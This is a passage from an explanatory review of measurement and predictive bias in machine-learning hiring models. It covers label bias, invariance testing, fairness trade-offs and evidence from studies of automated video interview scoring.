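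Their main measure covers only people whose label in the test data is favourable. It is the share the model classifies correctly in the advantaged group minus the share it classifies correctly in the disadvantaged group. A gap of 0.2 could mean that the model recognises 80% of creditworthy older applicants but only 60% of creditworthy younger ones. The table lists the datasets by how well the other inputs reveal a person's group.

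| Dataset (group compared) | Favourable label | AUC for guessing the group | Gap with no labels changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (gender) | Disease present | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| US incomes (marital status) | Income above $50,000 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| US communities (race) | Low violent crime | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
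| US incomes (gender) | Income above $50,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images (skin type) | Condition present | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German loans (age) | Good credit risk | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS defendants (race) | No re-offence | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment (race) | Employed | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

(Detecting disease counts as favourable because it leads to treatment.)

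The harm was largest where the labels were biased and the data contained strong proxies. When every favourable label was changed, the gap was widest in the community crime data, at 0.67. It grew most in the X-rays and the income data for gender, by 0.47 each, and hardly changed in the two datasets with the weakest proxies.

The eight comparisons differ in many other ways, so they can't prove that proxies were the reason. Better evidence comes from repeating the experiment on the same data while removing the inputs most closely associated with the group, one at a time. In both the income and the employment data, each altered label then widened the gap less.

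A small gap can be misleading, however. In the employment data, changing the disadvantaged group's labels made the model miss more of the favourable cases in both groups, because the proxies were too weak for it to separate the groups well. The gap therefore stayed small, although the labels were still wrong.

Ceccon and colleagues found that having too little data on a group, often blamed for biased models, mattered less than they expected. When they left the disadvantaged group out of training, the gap between groups grew significantly in two of eight comparisons and shrank significantly in one. When 20% of the group's favourable labels were changed, six of the eight gaps were smaller with the group left out than with it included, though most of these differences were well within the variation between training runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to use these results as an excuse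 to neglect inclusion. They advise prioritising testing over training when data on disadvantaged groups is scarce.

In the experiment, "unbiased" test data means only data that the researchers didn't alter. The COMPAS labels had errors before the experiment, as arrest-based labels generally do, so the measured gaps aren't necessarily gaps between people with equal levels of the trait. None of the datasets contains job interviews. But a recorded voice reveals gender and often a person's first language, so interview models probably resemble the datasets with strong proxies, where biased labels did the most harm.

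### What the remedies cost

If the software that computes an input is at fault, repairing it needn't reduce accuracy. The call centre could pay people to transcribe the interviews, or train its speech recogniser on more second-language speech. Ezema and colleagues further trained a recogniser on Black speakers' speech, which reduced the errors and their effect on the assessments but didn't eliminate either.

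A simpler option is to drop inputs that create or exaggerate a difference between groups, as Tay and colleagues recommend. For example, if a model scores men as more dominant because of their low voices, even though men and women are labelled equally dominant, developers might remove pitch. To find such inputs, they can remove one set at a time, retrain the model, and check whether groups with equal labels get closer scores or whether the model's accuracy becomes more equal across groups. If the labels come from supervisors who penalise accents, though, this test will favour keeping the input that reveals accents.

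Inputs that reflect real differences should stay in the model. Older applicants may describe more difficult calls because they have handled more of them. If that experience makes them better agents, a model without the input would underrate experienced applicants of every age. Many inputs carry information about both skill and group, as Booth and colleagues suspect of the voice measures, so removing them also discards information about skill. Tay and colleagues warn that removing whatever works better for one group may make scores equally accurate only by lowering that group's accuracy to that of the worst-measured group.

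Preventing a model from telling the groups apart doesn't always make it much less accurate. In the example where skill averages 60 and 50 and r is 0.5, a model that can tell the groups apart has a typical error of about 7.1 points on people like the current staff, compared with about 7.5 for a weighted sum based on x alone. The weighted sum also removes the five-point gap between the groups at equal skill. In practice, it is hard to remove all traces of the group while keeping all the information about skill. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the input most closely linked to marital status greatly reduced the gap in the income data. Removing the input most closely linked to race had almost no effect in the employment data, where the proxies were already weak.

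A developer can keep a model from using group membership as a stand-in by training it on equal numbers of people from each group, with the same average and spread of labels. In the example, both groups might then average 55, and the model would give equally skilled people the same score on average. If the groups of applicants are equally skilled, this model's typical error is 7.1 points, against 7.5 for the model trained on all staff. If the applicants differ as the staff do, the figures are reversed.

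A representative sample is one alternative, but Tay and colleagues ask what it should represent. It could be the current workforce, the local community, the country, or everyone qualified to apply, though the make-up of the last group may be unknown. Matching throws away data and may leave mostly weak members of one group and strong members of the other. It also assumes that the labels are fair. Suppose the groups are equally skilled but supervisors rate second-language speakers five points too low. With inputs as noisy as those in the example, matching people on their ratings only halves the penalty the model learns, from 5 points to 2.5.

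Tay and colleagues hope that developers will eventually balance accuracy and bias in a single calculation. Psychologists who design selection tests have methods for choosing weights that balance predicted job performance against the diversity of the people selected. These methods make the trade-off visible, but a more diverse selection doesn't show that equally skilled people got equal scores.

Separate models for each group can be more accurate when cues mean different things between groups. Men and women may express the same trait in different words, for example, and separate models can learn each group's words. Tay and colleagues count any such split as bias, but they are less troubled by models that use different words for the same idea than by one that scores white applicants on their words and Black applicants on their faces. Separate models don't solve the stand-in problem. If the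 two groups of staff used for training average 60 and 50, the two applicants with a skill of 55 would still get 57.5 and 52.5, because each model pulls its predictions towards its own group's average.

The US ban on norming scores by race or sex limits these options. Booth and colleagues read it as barring an employer from giving facial-analysis software a person's skin colour to correct for its poorer performance on darker skin. Tay and colleagues think the ban probably also covers rescaling inputs separately for each group. A model could correct for women's more frequent smiles if it were given each person's sex, but on this reading a US employer would have to stop using smiles as an input, or find a cue that means the same for both sexes.

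## Statistical tests for measurement bias

A model can pass a check against biased labels by copying their bias, so an analyst should test the labels before testing the model.

### Testing the labels

The usual tests compare several measures of the same trait, because a single rating gives no way to separate an employee's skill from the supervisor's error. Suppose the call centre collects four measures, all on a scale from 1 to 5: the supervisor's rating, a trained assessor's grade, the result of a few test calls, and the average rating from customers. A factor model treats all four as imperfect reflections of one trait. The standard version, as Sočan (2026) gives it in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, is

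xᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼTᵢ + δᵢⱼ,

where x is employee i's result on measure j and T is the employee's skill, scaled to average zero in one of the groups. The intercept τ is the expected result for someone whose T is zero. The slope λ, or "loading", is the rise in the result for each extra unit of skill, and δ is everything else that affects the result.

Measurement invariance means that the relation between a trait and its measurement is the same in every group. Suppose supervisors' ratings have a slope of 0.6 on skill for everyone, but an intercept of 3.5 for native speakers and 3.0 for second-language speakers. Second-language speakers are then rated half a point lower than equally skilled native speakers. If the slopes differ, the gap changes with skill. Suppose the intercept is 3.5 for everyone, but the slope is 0.6 for native speakers and 0.3 for second-language speakers. At one unit above average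 skill, a native speaker gets 4.1 and a second-language speaker gets 3.8. At one unit below average, the native speaker gets 2.9 and the second-language speaker gets 3.2.

Analysts test for invariance in stages, following the levels that Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé (2018) set out in *Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests*. Configural invariance requires only that the same measures reflect the same traits in each group. Metric invariance adds equal slopes, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Strict invariance also requires δ to vary by the same amount in each group. The analyst first lets all these values differ between groups, then forces the slopes to be equal, then the intercepts, then the variance of δ. If the model fits the data much worse after one of these steps, the groups probably differ in the values just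 made equal.

Many researchers stop at scalar invariance, which ensures that equally skilled people get the same result on average. That may not be enough for decisions about individuals. For example, two groups of employees might have ratings that are right on average, but with random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. Among employees whose skill deserves a 4, 16% in the first group and 31% in the second would then fall below a cut-off of 3.5.

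In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) applied a factor model to the high-school grades and SAT admissions-test scores of students at 176 US colleges. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in SAT mathematics than white students with the same standing on the underlying factor. A statistical test rejected equal intercepts in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and white students and 29.9% of those between Hispanic and white students. The researchers found no such difference for the SAT writing test.

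These results, like those of every test of this kind, depend on the assumption that at least one measure works the same way for both groups. The analyst can find a measure that behaves differently from the others, but cannot distinguish a penalty that affects all of them from a real difference in skill. If all four of the call centre's measures have a slope of 0.6 and include a half-point penalty for a foreign accent, the data will look the same as if second-language speakers were 0.83 units less skilled.

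For yes-or-no items, such as a checklist on which supervisors tick "calms angry callers", analysts test for differential item functioning, which occurs when equally skilled members of two groups have different chances of getting a tick. One common method compares employees who have the same total number of ticks, as a substitute for equal skill. This method misses a bias that affects every item, because the bias lowers the total too. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that studies relying only on observed measures can't, in general, establish whether measurement bias is present.

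### Comparing scores with labels

If the labels look sound, the analyst can test for machine-learning measurement bias (MLMB), a difference between groups in how the model works when judged against the labels. Tay and colleagues describe four kinds of comparison for detecting it.

| What the analyst compares | What the comparison needs | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of people with equal labels | Enough people from each group at several label levels | Gaps at levels that the analyst didn't check |
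| Averages and spreads of scores | Groups with matching labels, or a comparison of the gap in scores with the gap in labels | Errors that cancel out; matched samples may not represent their groups |
| Accuracy in each group | A suitable measure, such as correlation or average squared error | Correlation misses a constant penalty and depends on how much the labels vary |
| Regression lines in each group | Enough people, and a roughly straight-line relation | Bends in the relation; small or unequal groups can hide a difference |

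The regression predicts the score S from the label Y, the group G and the product of the two:

S = b₀ + b₁Y + b₂G + b₃(Y × G) + error.

If G is 1 for second-language speakers and 0 for native speakers, b₂ is the gap between the two groups' lines where the label is zero, and b₃ is the difference between their slopes. When both are zero, the same line fits both groups.

The regression can reveal a bias that does not show up in average scores. In an earlier example, a model scored native speakers exactly right but shrank second-language speakers' scores halfway towards 50. If the labels are accurate, the native speakers' line is S = Y and the second-language speakers' line is S = 25 + 0.5Y. The lines cross at 50, the average label in both groups, so the average scores are equal. Comparing only people with labels of 50 would also show no difference. But among people with labels of 80, native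 speakers score 80 and second-language speakers score 65. The second-language speakers' scores also have half the spread.

Here b₃ is −0.5, which correctly shows the flatter line. The coefficient b₂ is 25, but it describes only employees with a label of zero, and there may be none. It could be misread as a large advantage for second-language speakers in general. If the analyst first subtracts 50 from each label, b₂ becomes zero and b₃ stays at −0.5.

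All these comparisons are less certain for small groups. If scores and labels correlate at 0.5 among 50 second-language speakers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. The model could be much less accurate for second-language speakers in general without the difference being statistically significant. A group's correlation may also be lower simply because its labels vary less, as with range restriction.

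### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Comparing groups doesn't show whether a score measures the intended trait. The model that predicted attendance at company social events treated both groups alike and was still useless for hiring. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to help with this problem. It is a table of correlations between measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

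Suppose the call centre has models that score patience and product knowledge from interviews, and assessors who grade the same two traits from test calls. The correlations might be:

| | Model: patience | Model: knowledge | Test calls: patience | Test calls: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: patience | 0.85 | | | |
| Model: knowledge | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
| Test calls: patience | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.75 | |
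| Test calls: knowledge | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The diagonal shows each measure's reliability. The two measures of patience correlate at 0.40 and the two measures of knowledge at 0.38, which is some evidence of what Jacobs and Wallach call convergent validity. But the model's patience score correlates almost as strongly with knowledge on the test calls (0.32), and much more strongly with the model's knowledge score (0.70). Patience and knowledge are only weakly related on the test calls, so the two model scores have poor discriminant validity and probably reflect something else that they share, such as how comfortable applicants are on camera.

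The analyst can make a separate matrix for each group. If the two measures of patience correlated at 0.40 among native speakers but 0.20 among second-language speakers, with similar spreads, at least one of them would probably measure patience less accurately in the second group. But correlations don't change if a model takes five points off everyone in a group, so the matrix can't detect a constant penalty. The methods also need to have different sources of error. If assessors and interview models both reward a local accent, their agreement will make both look more valid than they are.

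### Predictive bias

A score has predictive bias if people with the same score later have different average outcomes depending on their group. This reverses the comparison that defines measurement bias. The psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed a widely used test for predictive bias in 1968. The analyst fits a line predicting the outcome from the score in each group, and the score passes if the lines are the same. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) point out that professional standards for testing adopted this definition of bias.

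MLMB and predictive bias are easy to confuse in a hiring model because the label is often also the outcome. If the call centre's model predicts next year's supervisor ratings, the analyst can test for either bias using the same scores and ratings. The test for MLMB compares groups' scores among people with equal ratings, while the test for predictive bias compares groups' ratings among people with equal scores. The two tests can indicate bias in opposite directions.

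Researchers have long disagreed about whether ability tests are biased. Studies typically find that members of low-scoring minority groups later perform worse than predicted from the majority's data, a pattern called overprediction. Some conclude that the tests favour minorities. Borsboom and colleagues reply that predicting test scores from later performance could show, in the same data, that minority members get lower scores than equally successful members of the majority.

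### Why both kinds of equality rarely hold

This can happen without prejudice. Suppose, for example, that true skill averages 55 among native speakers and 50 among second-language speakers. Everyone's raw score equals true skill plus random error, with a reliability of 0.6 in each group. Raw scores therefore measure both groups equally well, and people with a true skill of 55 average a raw score of 55 in either group.

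The earlier formula for predicting skill from a noisy indicator, which the psychologist Truman Kelley published in the 1920s, gives expected skill as 0.6 times the raw score plus 0.4 times the group average. At a raw score of 55, expected skill is 55 for native speakers and 53 for second-language speakers. The raw score therefore overpredicts the skill of these second-language speakers by two points.

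The company could remove the overprediction by replacing raw scores with these expected values, which are calibrated within each group. But second-language speakers whose true skill is 55 average 55 on the raw score, which the formula turns into 53, while equally skilled native speakers still average 55.

| | Native speakers | Second-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw score of people with a true skill of 55 | 55 | 55 |
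| Average true skill of people with a raw score of 55 | 55 | 53 |
| Average calibrated score of people with a true skill of 55 | 55 | 53 |
| Average true skill of people with a calibrated score of 55 | 55 | 55 |

Raw scores have predictive bias but no measurement bias, and the reverse is true of calibrated scores. In both cases the gap is 5 × (1 − 0.6), or two points. Doubling the interview's length with equally good questions would raise the reliability to 0.75 and reduce the gap to 1.25 points.

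The same arithmetic applies when the analyst compares scores with labels. If groups differ in their average label, a model calibrated within each group will give people with the same label different average scores depending on their group, unless it predicts the labels perfectly. Tay and colleagues mostly discuss groups with the same distribution of labels, where this problem doesn't arise.

Sočan shows that unequal reliability also creates a conflict. Suppose both groups average 50, but raw scores have a reliability of 0.8 for native speakers and 0.5 for second-language speakers, perhaps because of poor transcripts. A raw score of 70 then implies an expected skill of 66 for a native speaker and 60 for a second-language speaker. At a raw score of 30, the figures are 34 and 40. An invariant measure with random error therefore needs equal group averages and equal reliability for equal scores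 to imply equal expected skill.

Roger Millsap proved more generally in 1997 that, under a factor model, measurement invariance and equal prediction lines can't both hold when groups differ in their average level of the trait, except in a few unusual cases. Both can fail, though. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (Millsap, 1998) gives conditions under which groups have different prediction lines even though neither the test nor the outcome is biased.

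Equal prediction lines across groups don't show that an employer's score measures everyone equally well. If the groups differ in average skill and the score contains random error, equal lines normally indicate measurement bias. Different lines don't prove measurement bias either, because random error alone can produce them.

Culpepper and colleagues found some support for this explanation in their college data. When they corrected for measurement error in the predictors of first-year grades, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences between the groups' intercepts were no longer significant. Some of the differences that lost significance may still have been real, because the correction also makes estimates less precise. Most of the differences remained significant, so random error in the predictors is probably not the whole explanation.

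### Choosing between the two

Borsboom and colleagues would give up equal prediction as a criterion for an unbiased test. They argue that a test is hardly unbiased if equally intelligent people get different scores because of their ethnicity, and that predictive bias depends on which outcome researchers choose and when they record it. They also cite Millsap's finding that test developers can sometimes equalise the groups' prediction lines by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group.

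These arguments are strong when the purpose is to measure a trait. An employer has more reason to care about prediction, because it is hiring for a particular outcome. But then the outcome has to be fair, and supervisors' ratings may not be.

Using group averages to improve predictions also raises an ethical problem. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, accepts it for diagnosing illness, where accuracy matters most, but rejects it for selection. He sees selection as a contest, and two people with the same test result would have different chances. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but warn that ignoring group membership also has drawbacks. If more of the people accepted from a minority group turn out to be unsuitable, others may use this to justify prejudice.

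### Equal measurement and equal error rates

Machine-learning audits often check whether selection mistakes are equally common in each group. Borsboom and colleagues call this equality selection invariance and require four figures to match across groups. In hiring, sensitivity is the share of suitable applicants the employer accepts, and specificity is the share of unsuitable applicants it rejects. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted applicants who are suitable, and the negative predictive value is the share of rejected applicants who are unsuitable.

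An invariant test provably can't have equal sensitivity and specificity across two groups when the groups have different average levels of the trait but equal spreads, and trait and error are both normally distributed. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are higher in the group with the higher average, while specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the other group.

In their simplest example, every applicant is suitable, with an ability of either 1 or 2, and the employer accepts anyone who scores above 0. Random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 1, so the test wrongly rejects 16% of people with an ability of 1 and 2% of people with an ability of 2, whatever their group. In one group, 80% of people have the lower ability, and in the other only 20% do, so the test wrongly rejects about 13% of the first group and 5% of the second. The rates differ because more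 people in the first group have an ability close to the cut-off, where random error is more likely to cause a wrong rejection.

Borsboom and colleagues also simulated groups whose averages were one standard deviation apart, with the employer accepting the top 5% or 25% of all applicants. Sensitivity was consistently 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the lower-scoring group. With less reliable tests, the positive predictive value could be up to 20 points lower.

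Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected two inequalities that the original result had reversed for groups with unequal spreads. They also proved the conflict for a wider range of distributions and for any test on which the chance of acceptance rises with ability. When the spreads are unequal, their proof guarantees a difference in only two of the four figures, either sensitivity and positive predictive value or specificity and negative predictive value.

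Heesen and Romeijn compare this with a better-known result in machine learning, published in 2017 by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. If two groups contain different shares of suitable people, an imperfect test with the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups will have different predictive values. Borsboom and colleagues begin with a stricter requirement, that the test treat both groups equally at every level of ability. They find that sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values then differ between the groups when the spreads of ability are equal. An audit that finds unequal error rates has therefore found a real difference in how often the employer makes mistakes, but the measure is not necessarily biased.

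More reliable scores reduce the conflict. Borsboom and colleagues recommend concentrating on people near the cut-off, because most mistakes happen there. The call centre could add questions that separate adequate applicants from slightly weaker ones, instead of lengthening the whole interview. It should also estimate reliability among its actual applicants. If weak candidates rarely apply, the applicants will be more alike than people in general, so the same amount of random error will make their scores less reliable.

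### Testing without a trusted measure of the trait

The call centre has no measure of skill that everyone trusts, but it can still test how consistently the model scores applicants by asking them to record a second interview a week later. If the two scores agree less closely for second-language speakers than for native speakers, and the spread of scores is similar in both groups, the model measures second-language speakers less consistently.

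The company could also change something irrelevant to skill and see whether the score changes. For example, it could hire actors to give the same answers in different accents, at the same pace and in the same manner. The company doesn't need to know how good the answers are, because the words are identical. If one accent regularly gets lower scores, the speech recogniser or the model's weights must be responding to it. The experiment doesn't test whether the interview gives second-language speakers a fair chance to demonstrate their skill.

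A factor model is more informative when its measures have different weaknesses. An accent may affect supervisors' and customers' opinions of an employee, but it less obviously affects whether the employee enters a refund correctly. The analyst could assume that the refund records are equally accurate for both groups and test the other measures, then repeat the analysis, making that assumption about a different measure. If supervisors' ratings look too low for second-language speakers each time, the evidence that the ratings are biased is stronger, though the measures assumed to be equally accurate could still share a bias.

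If the company doesn't know the size of the label bias, it can report how much its conclusion depends on that size. In the simple case, the total bias is d + m, the label gap plus the model gap. Suppose the company is confident that its model scores second-language speakers one point lower than other speakers with the same label, and thinks their labels are between zero and five points too low. The total bias is then between one and six points, so the company can reject the claim that its scores are unbiased without knowing d exactly. If the model instead scored them two points higher, the total would be between −2 and 3, and the company couldn't say which group the scores favoured.

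## Evidence from automated interview scoring

Models that score recorded interviews agree fairly well with people who watch the same recordings. They agree much less with applicants' self-descriptions, and their scores correlate only modestly with later job performance.

### Two labels for one personality

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained models on two labels for the same people. They collected 1,073 mock interviews in three samples. In the first, 324 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, spoke for about three minutes on subjects such as their dream job. In the other two, 432 and 317 students answered questions for about seven minutes. The models scored the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

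One label was a self-report, the participant's own answers to a questionnaire of 50 or 60 items. The other was the average rating from at least three trained raters, who watched the recording and filled in a ten-item questionnaire about the participant. Hickman and colleagues call these raters interviewers, although they only watched recordings. The inputs were words and two-word phrases from an automatic transcript, measures of the voice, and movements of the head and face. The algorithm combined them in a weighted sum, with a penalty that shrinks the weights and can set many of them to zero.

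The researchers tested each model on people left out of its training. Scores from models trained on self-reports correlated with self-reports at only 0.12 on average. Models trained on ratings did much better, at 0.40. The table covers the models trained on ratings. Its last two columns come from a fourth sample of 99 students, who answered the same questions twice.

| Trait | Self-reports with ratings | Scores with ratings | First with second interview, same model | First with second interview, different models |
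|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Hickman and colleagues compare the models' accuracy with the reliability of a single rater, which averaged 0.46 in the first sample. Some models did as well as one person by that standard, but it is lenient because the models had to match an average of several ratings, which is more reliable than a single rating. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.46, an extra rater's scores would correlate at almost 0.6 with the average of three others. Only the extraversion models did better.

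### Personality or first impression

The raters' and the model's scores were based on the same few minutes of behaviour, while the questionnaire covered a person's conduct in general, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.40 doesn't show that ratings measure personality better. If a talkative person was tired and spoke little that day, both the raters and the model would underestimate that person's extraversion, and their scores would agree.

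For conscientiousness, the two labels, ratings and self-reports, were almost uncorrelated (0.09). The scores correlated with the ratings at 0.42. If the ratings were the only link between the scores and the self-reports, the scores would correlate with the self-reports at about 0.04.

Self-reports aren't fully accurate either, because people tend to flatter themselves and have more reason to when they want a job. Hickman and colleagues draw on a theory that separates how people see themselves (identity) from how others see them (reputation). Research has found that both help to predict behaviour, and an employer may care more about reputation, since customers and coworkers respond to what they see. But reputation usually comes from people who have known someone for months or years, and raters who have watched a stranger for seven minutes can report only a first impression.

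The students' school records give some indication of what goes into that impression. Students in both samples reported their high-school grades and their scores on the ACT, a US college admissions test. The table shows how three measures of conscientiousness correlated with each. Each model scored only students from samples it was not trained on, which gives four results for each outcome.

| Measure of conscientiousness | High-school grades | ACT score |
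|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.22 and 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.15 |
| Raters | 0.09 and 0.10 | 0.17 and 0.23 |
| Models trained on ratings | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.22 |

Self-reported conscientiousness was more closely related to grades, which reward steady work, than to ACT scores. Raters' scores were more closely related to the ACT than to grades, and the models' scores were related to both about equally. Only 222 students in one sample and 162 in the other reported an ACT score, so chance could explain differences of this size. Still, the pattern suggests that people who speak well seem conscientious to strangers. Consistent with this, the conscientiousness models in all three samples gave higher scores to people who spoke more and used longer words, and lower scores to people who often said words like "OK" and "yes".

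If interviews reveal verbal ability, a developer could try to score ability directly. Hickman and colleagues expect cognitive ability to predict job performance better than broad personality traits do. In *Are automated video interviews smart enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) examined the reliability, validity and bias of models that assess cognitive ability from interviews. Ability has an advantage as a target because a test with right and wrong answers can supply a label that doesn't depend on the impression an applicant makes.

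The evidence that the scores measure personality is strongest for extraversion. The two labels agreed best on this trait, and the models in all three samples relied on the number of words, loudness, speed of speech and variation in smiling, which are close to what people mean by extraversion. For the other traits, a general impression may explain much of the agreement. In the third sample, a model's scores for different traits correlated with each other at 0.38 on average, as strongly as each score correlated with the rating of its own trait.

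Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that raters may agree because they share stereotypes about appearance or habits of interpreting behaviour. They also suggest that an apparent rating error can contain real information, since some desirable qualities are correlated. They can't separate these explanations with their data.

### Second interviews and new questions

Some students were interviewed twice, about 16 days apart on average. Models trained on ratings gave scores that correlated at 0.50 between the two interviews. An earlier study found lower correlations, 0.26 to 0.35, for human-scored interviews a year apart, but a year leaves more time for change. Personality questionnaires have shown correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 over six years.

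The researchers also compared one model's score for a student's first interview with another model's score for the same student's second. The two models used the same kind of inputs and the same target but were trained on different samples. For extraversion, switching models made little difference. For emotional stability, a single model's scores for the two interviews correlated at only 0.23, and switching models reduced this to 0.05, so one model's score was almost useless for predicting the other's.

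Consistent scores were not always valid. Models trained on self-reports of emotional stability gave people similar scores in both interviews, with a correlation of 0.76, but in new samples their scores correlated with self-reports at only about 0.10. The scores reflected something stable about how people speak or look that had little to do with emotional stability.

Some vendors let employers write their own interview questions, so Hickman and colleagues tested each model on the samples with different questions. Average agreement with the ratings fell only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.37. They conclude that changing the questions may be justifiable, though the effect varied by trait. For models trained on the second sample, agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.52 for conscientiousness but fell from 0.44 to 0.28 for agreeableness. For models trained on self-reports, average agreement fell below 0.1.

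Participants in all four samples did mock interviews for pay or course credit. Many of the students took the exercise seriously, and some re-recorded their answers several times. But real applicants have more reason to rehearse and hide their weaknesses.

### Gaps between women and men

Booth and colleagues used their 511 mock interviews to check whether models trained on raters' judgements treat women and men alike. In the table, a gap is the difference between women's and men's averages divided by the standard deviation, and a positive gap means women scored higher.

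| Quality | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Gap in ratings | Gap in scores | Gap expected from bunching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
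| Emotional stability | 0.28 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −0.66 | −1.16 |

The gap was wider in the scores than in the ratings for every quality listed. (The model for agreeableness was too inaccurate to be worth testing.) Booth and colleagues treat the wider gap as possible evidence of bias, but they point out that the scores ranged only from about 3 to 6, while the ratings ran from 1 to 7. The same difference in points is a larger share of the standard deviation when scores are less spread out.

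A rough calculation shows how much bunching could widen the gap. Suppose a calibrated model reproduces the raters' gap exactly, in points. If its scores correlate with the ratings at 0.43, they have 0.43 times the spread, so a gap of 0.11 standard deviations in the ratings becomes 0.11 / 0.43, or 0.26, in the scores. The last column applies this calculation to each quality. Bunching could account for most of the widening in hireability and all of it in openness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. For extraversion, the gap in scores is more than twice what bunching would produce. The model may have linked something about women's voices or faces to extraversion.

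The differences in accuracy are weaker evidence. The largest is for extraversion, where accuracy is 0.42 for women and 0.54 for men. With only about 190 men in the sample, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Bunching still affects who gets the job, whatever its cause. Booth and colleagues simulated an employer who accepts the top 10% of candidates. The employer would accept 10% of both women and men if it used the raters' hireability judgements, but 11% of women and 8% of men if it used the model's scores. Only about 50 people would be accepted in total, and the two rates would have matched if about four of the women's places had gone to men.

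The direction of the gap also depends on the data. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with in-person mock interviews, in which automated scores often favoured men on professional and social skills. Its researchers suspected that the raters who supplied the labels had stereotyped the applicants.

### A vendor's competency scores

Liff, Mondragon and colleagues studied real applicants in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, a company that sells interview software, so they had a commercial interest in good results. The study is still valuable because outsiders rarely have access to so many real interviews or to records of how applicants later performed.

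HireVue's models score 15 competencies, such as adaptability, problem solving and communication. They use only the words of an answer, not the voice or face. Their input combines a list of the words the applicant used with 768 numbers from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that represents words according to their context.

To create the labels, the company hired and trained 30 people to rate almost 30,000 recorded answers. At least two people rated each answer, using a scale that described weak, average and strong behaviour for the competency. The models' scores correlated with these ratings at 0.66 on average, ranging from 0.55 for team orientation to 0.74 for compassion. The ratings had a reliability of about 0.66, so even a perfect model's scores would correlate with them at only about 0.81.

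These results are much better than those for personality. Liff and colleagues suggest that judging specific behaviour in a single answer is easier than judging a whole personality, for both people and models. The company also had far more training data. The scores were also more consistent. When applicants were interviewed again, typically after a few weeks, their first and second scores had an average correlation of 0.72.

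The models were less successful at separating competencies. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average. Communication scores overlapped most with the others, correlating at 0.74 with them but at only 0.66 with human ratings of communication. Communication and composure scores from the same interview correlated at 0.83, more strongly than composure scores from two separate interviews, which correlated at 0.70.

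Some of this overlap comes from the design. HireVue scores communication on every answer, including the one about composure. The company also trained RoBERTa to predict communication ratings before using it to provide inputs to all 15 models. An employer who receives five separate competency scores may therefore be seeing mostly one judgement of how well the applicant talks. Liff and colleagues accept that the method probably has a shared effect on the scores, and note that human interviewers also struggle to rate competencies separately.

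The company also trained its models to produce similar average scores for different groups by penalising gaps by gender, race and age. Two psychologists decided how much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps. In the main sample, the remaining gaps ranged from 0.14 standard deviations against a group to 0.06 in its favour. But the company didn't have applicants' self-reported race, so it used software to guess race from video stills. The software was right 87% of the time in an earlier study, and its mistakes would tend to make the racial gaps look smaller than they are.

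It is unclear whether the penalty made the scores fairer. Raters scored Asian applicants 0.18 standard deviations below white applicants on communication, while the model scored them 0.04 below in a larger set of interviews. The model may have corrected a bias if the raters had penalised accents, or introduced one if the difference in communication was real.

### Links to performance at work

Hickman and colleagues had no data on job outcomes, so they used academic records instead. The personality scores explained 3–6% of the variation in high-school grades, which the students had earned before the interview. The scores explained 1–2% of the variation in college grades, and none of the college results was statistically significant. Liff and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the scores as predictive of college grades.

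Their own study goes further, because it compares interview scores with performance at five companies. Four of the groups worked in call centres.

| Job | Measure of performance | People | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling health insurance by phone | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | 0.27 |
| Retail call centre | Quality reviews by supervisors, adherence to standards, customer surveys | 165 | 0.23 |
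| Insurance customer service | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance in manufacturing | Supervisor's rating after three months | 292 | 0.20 |
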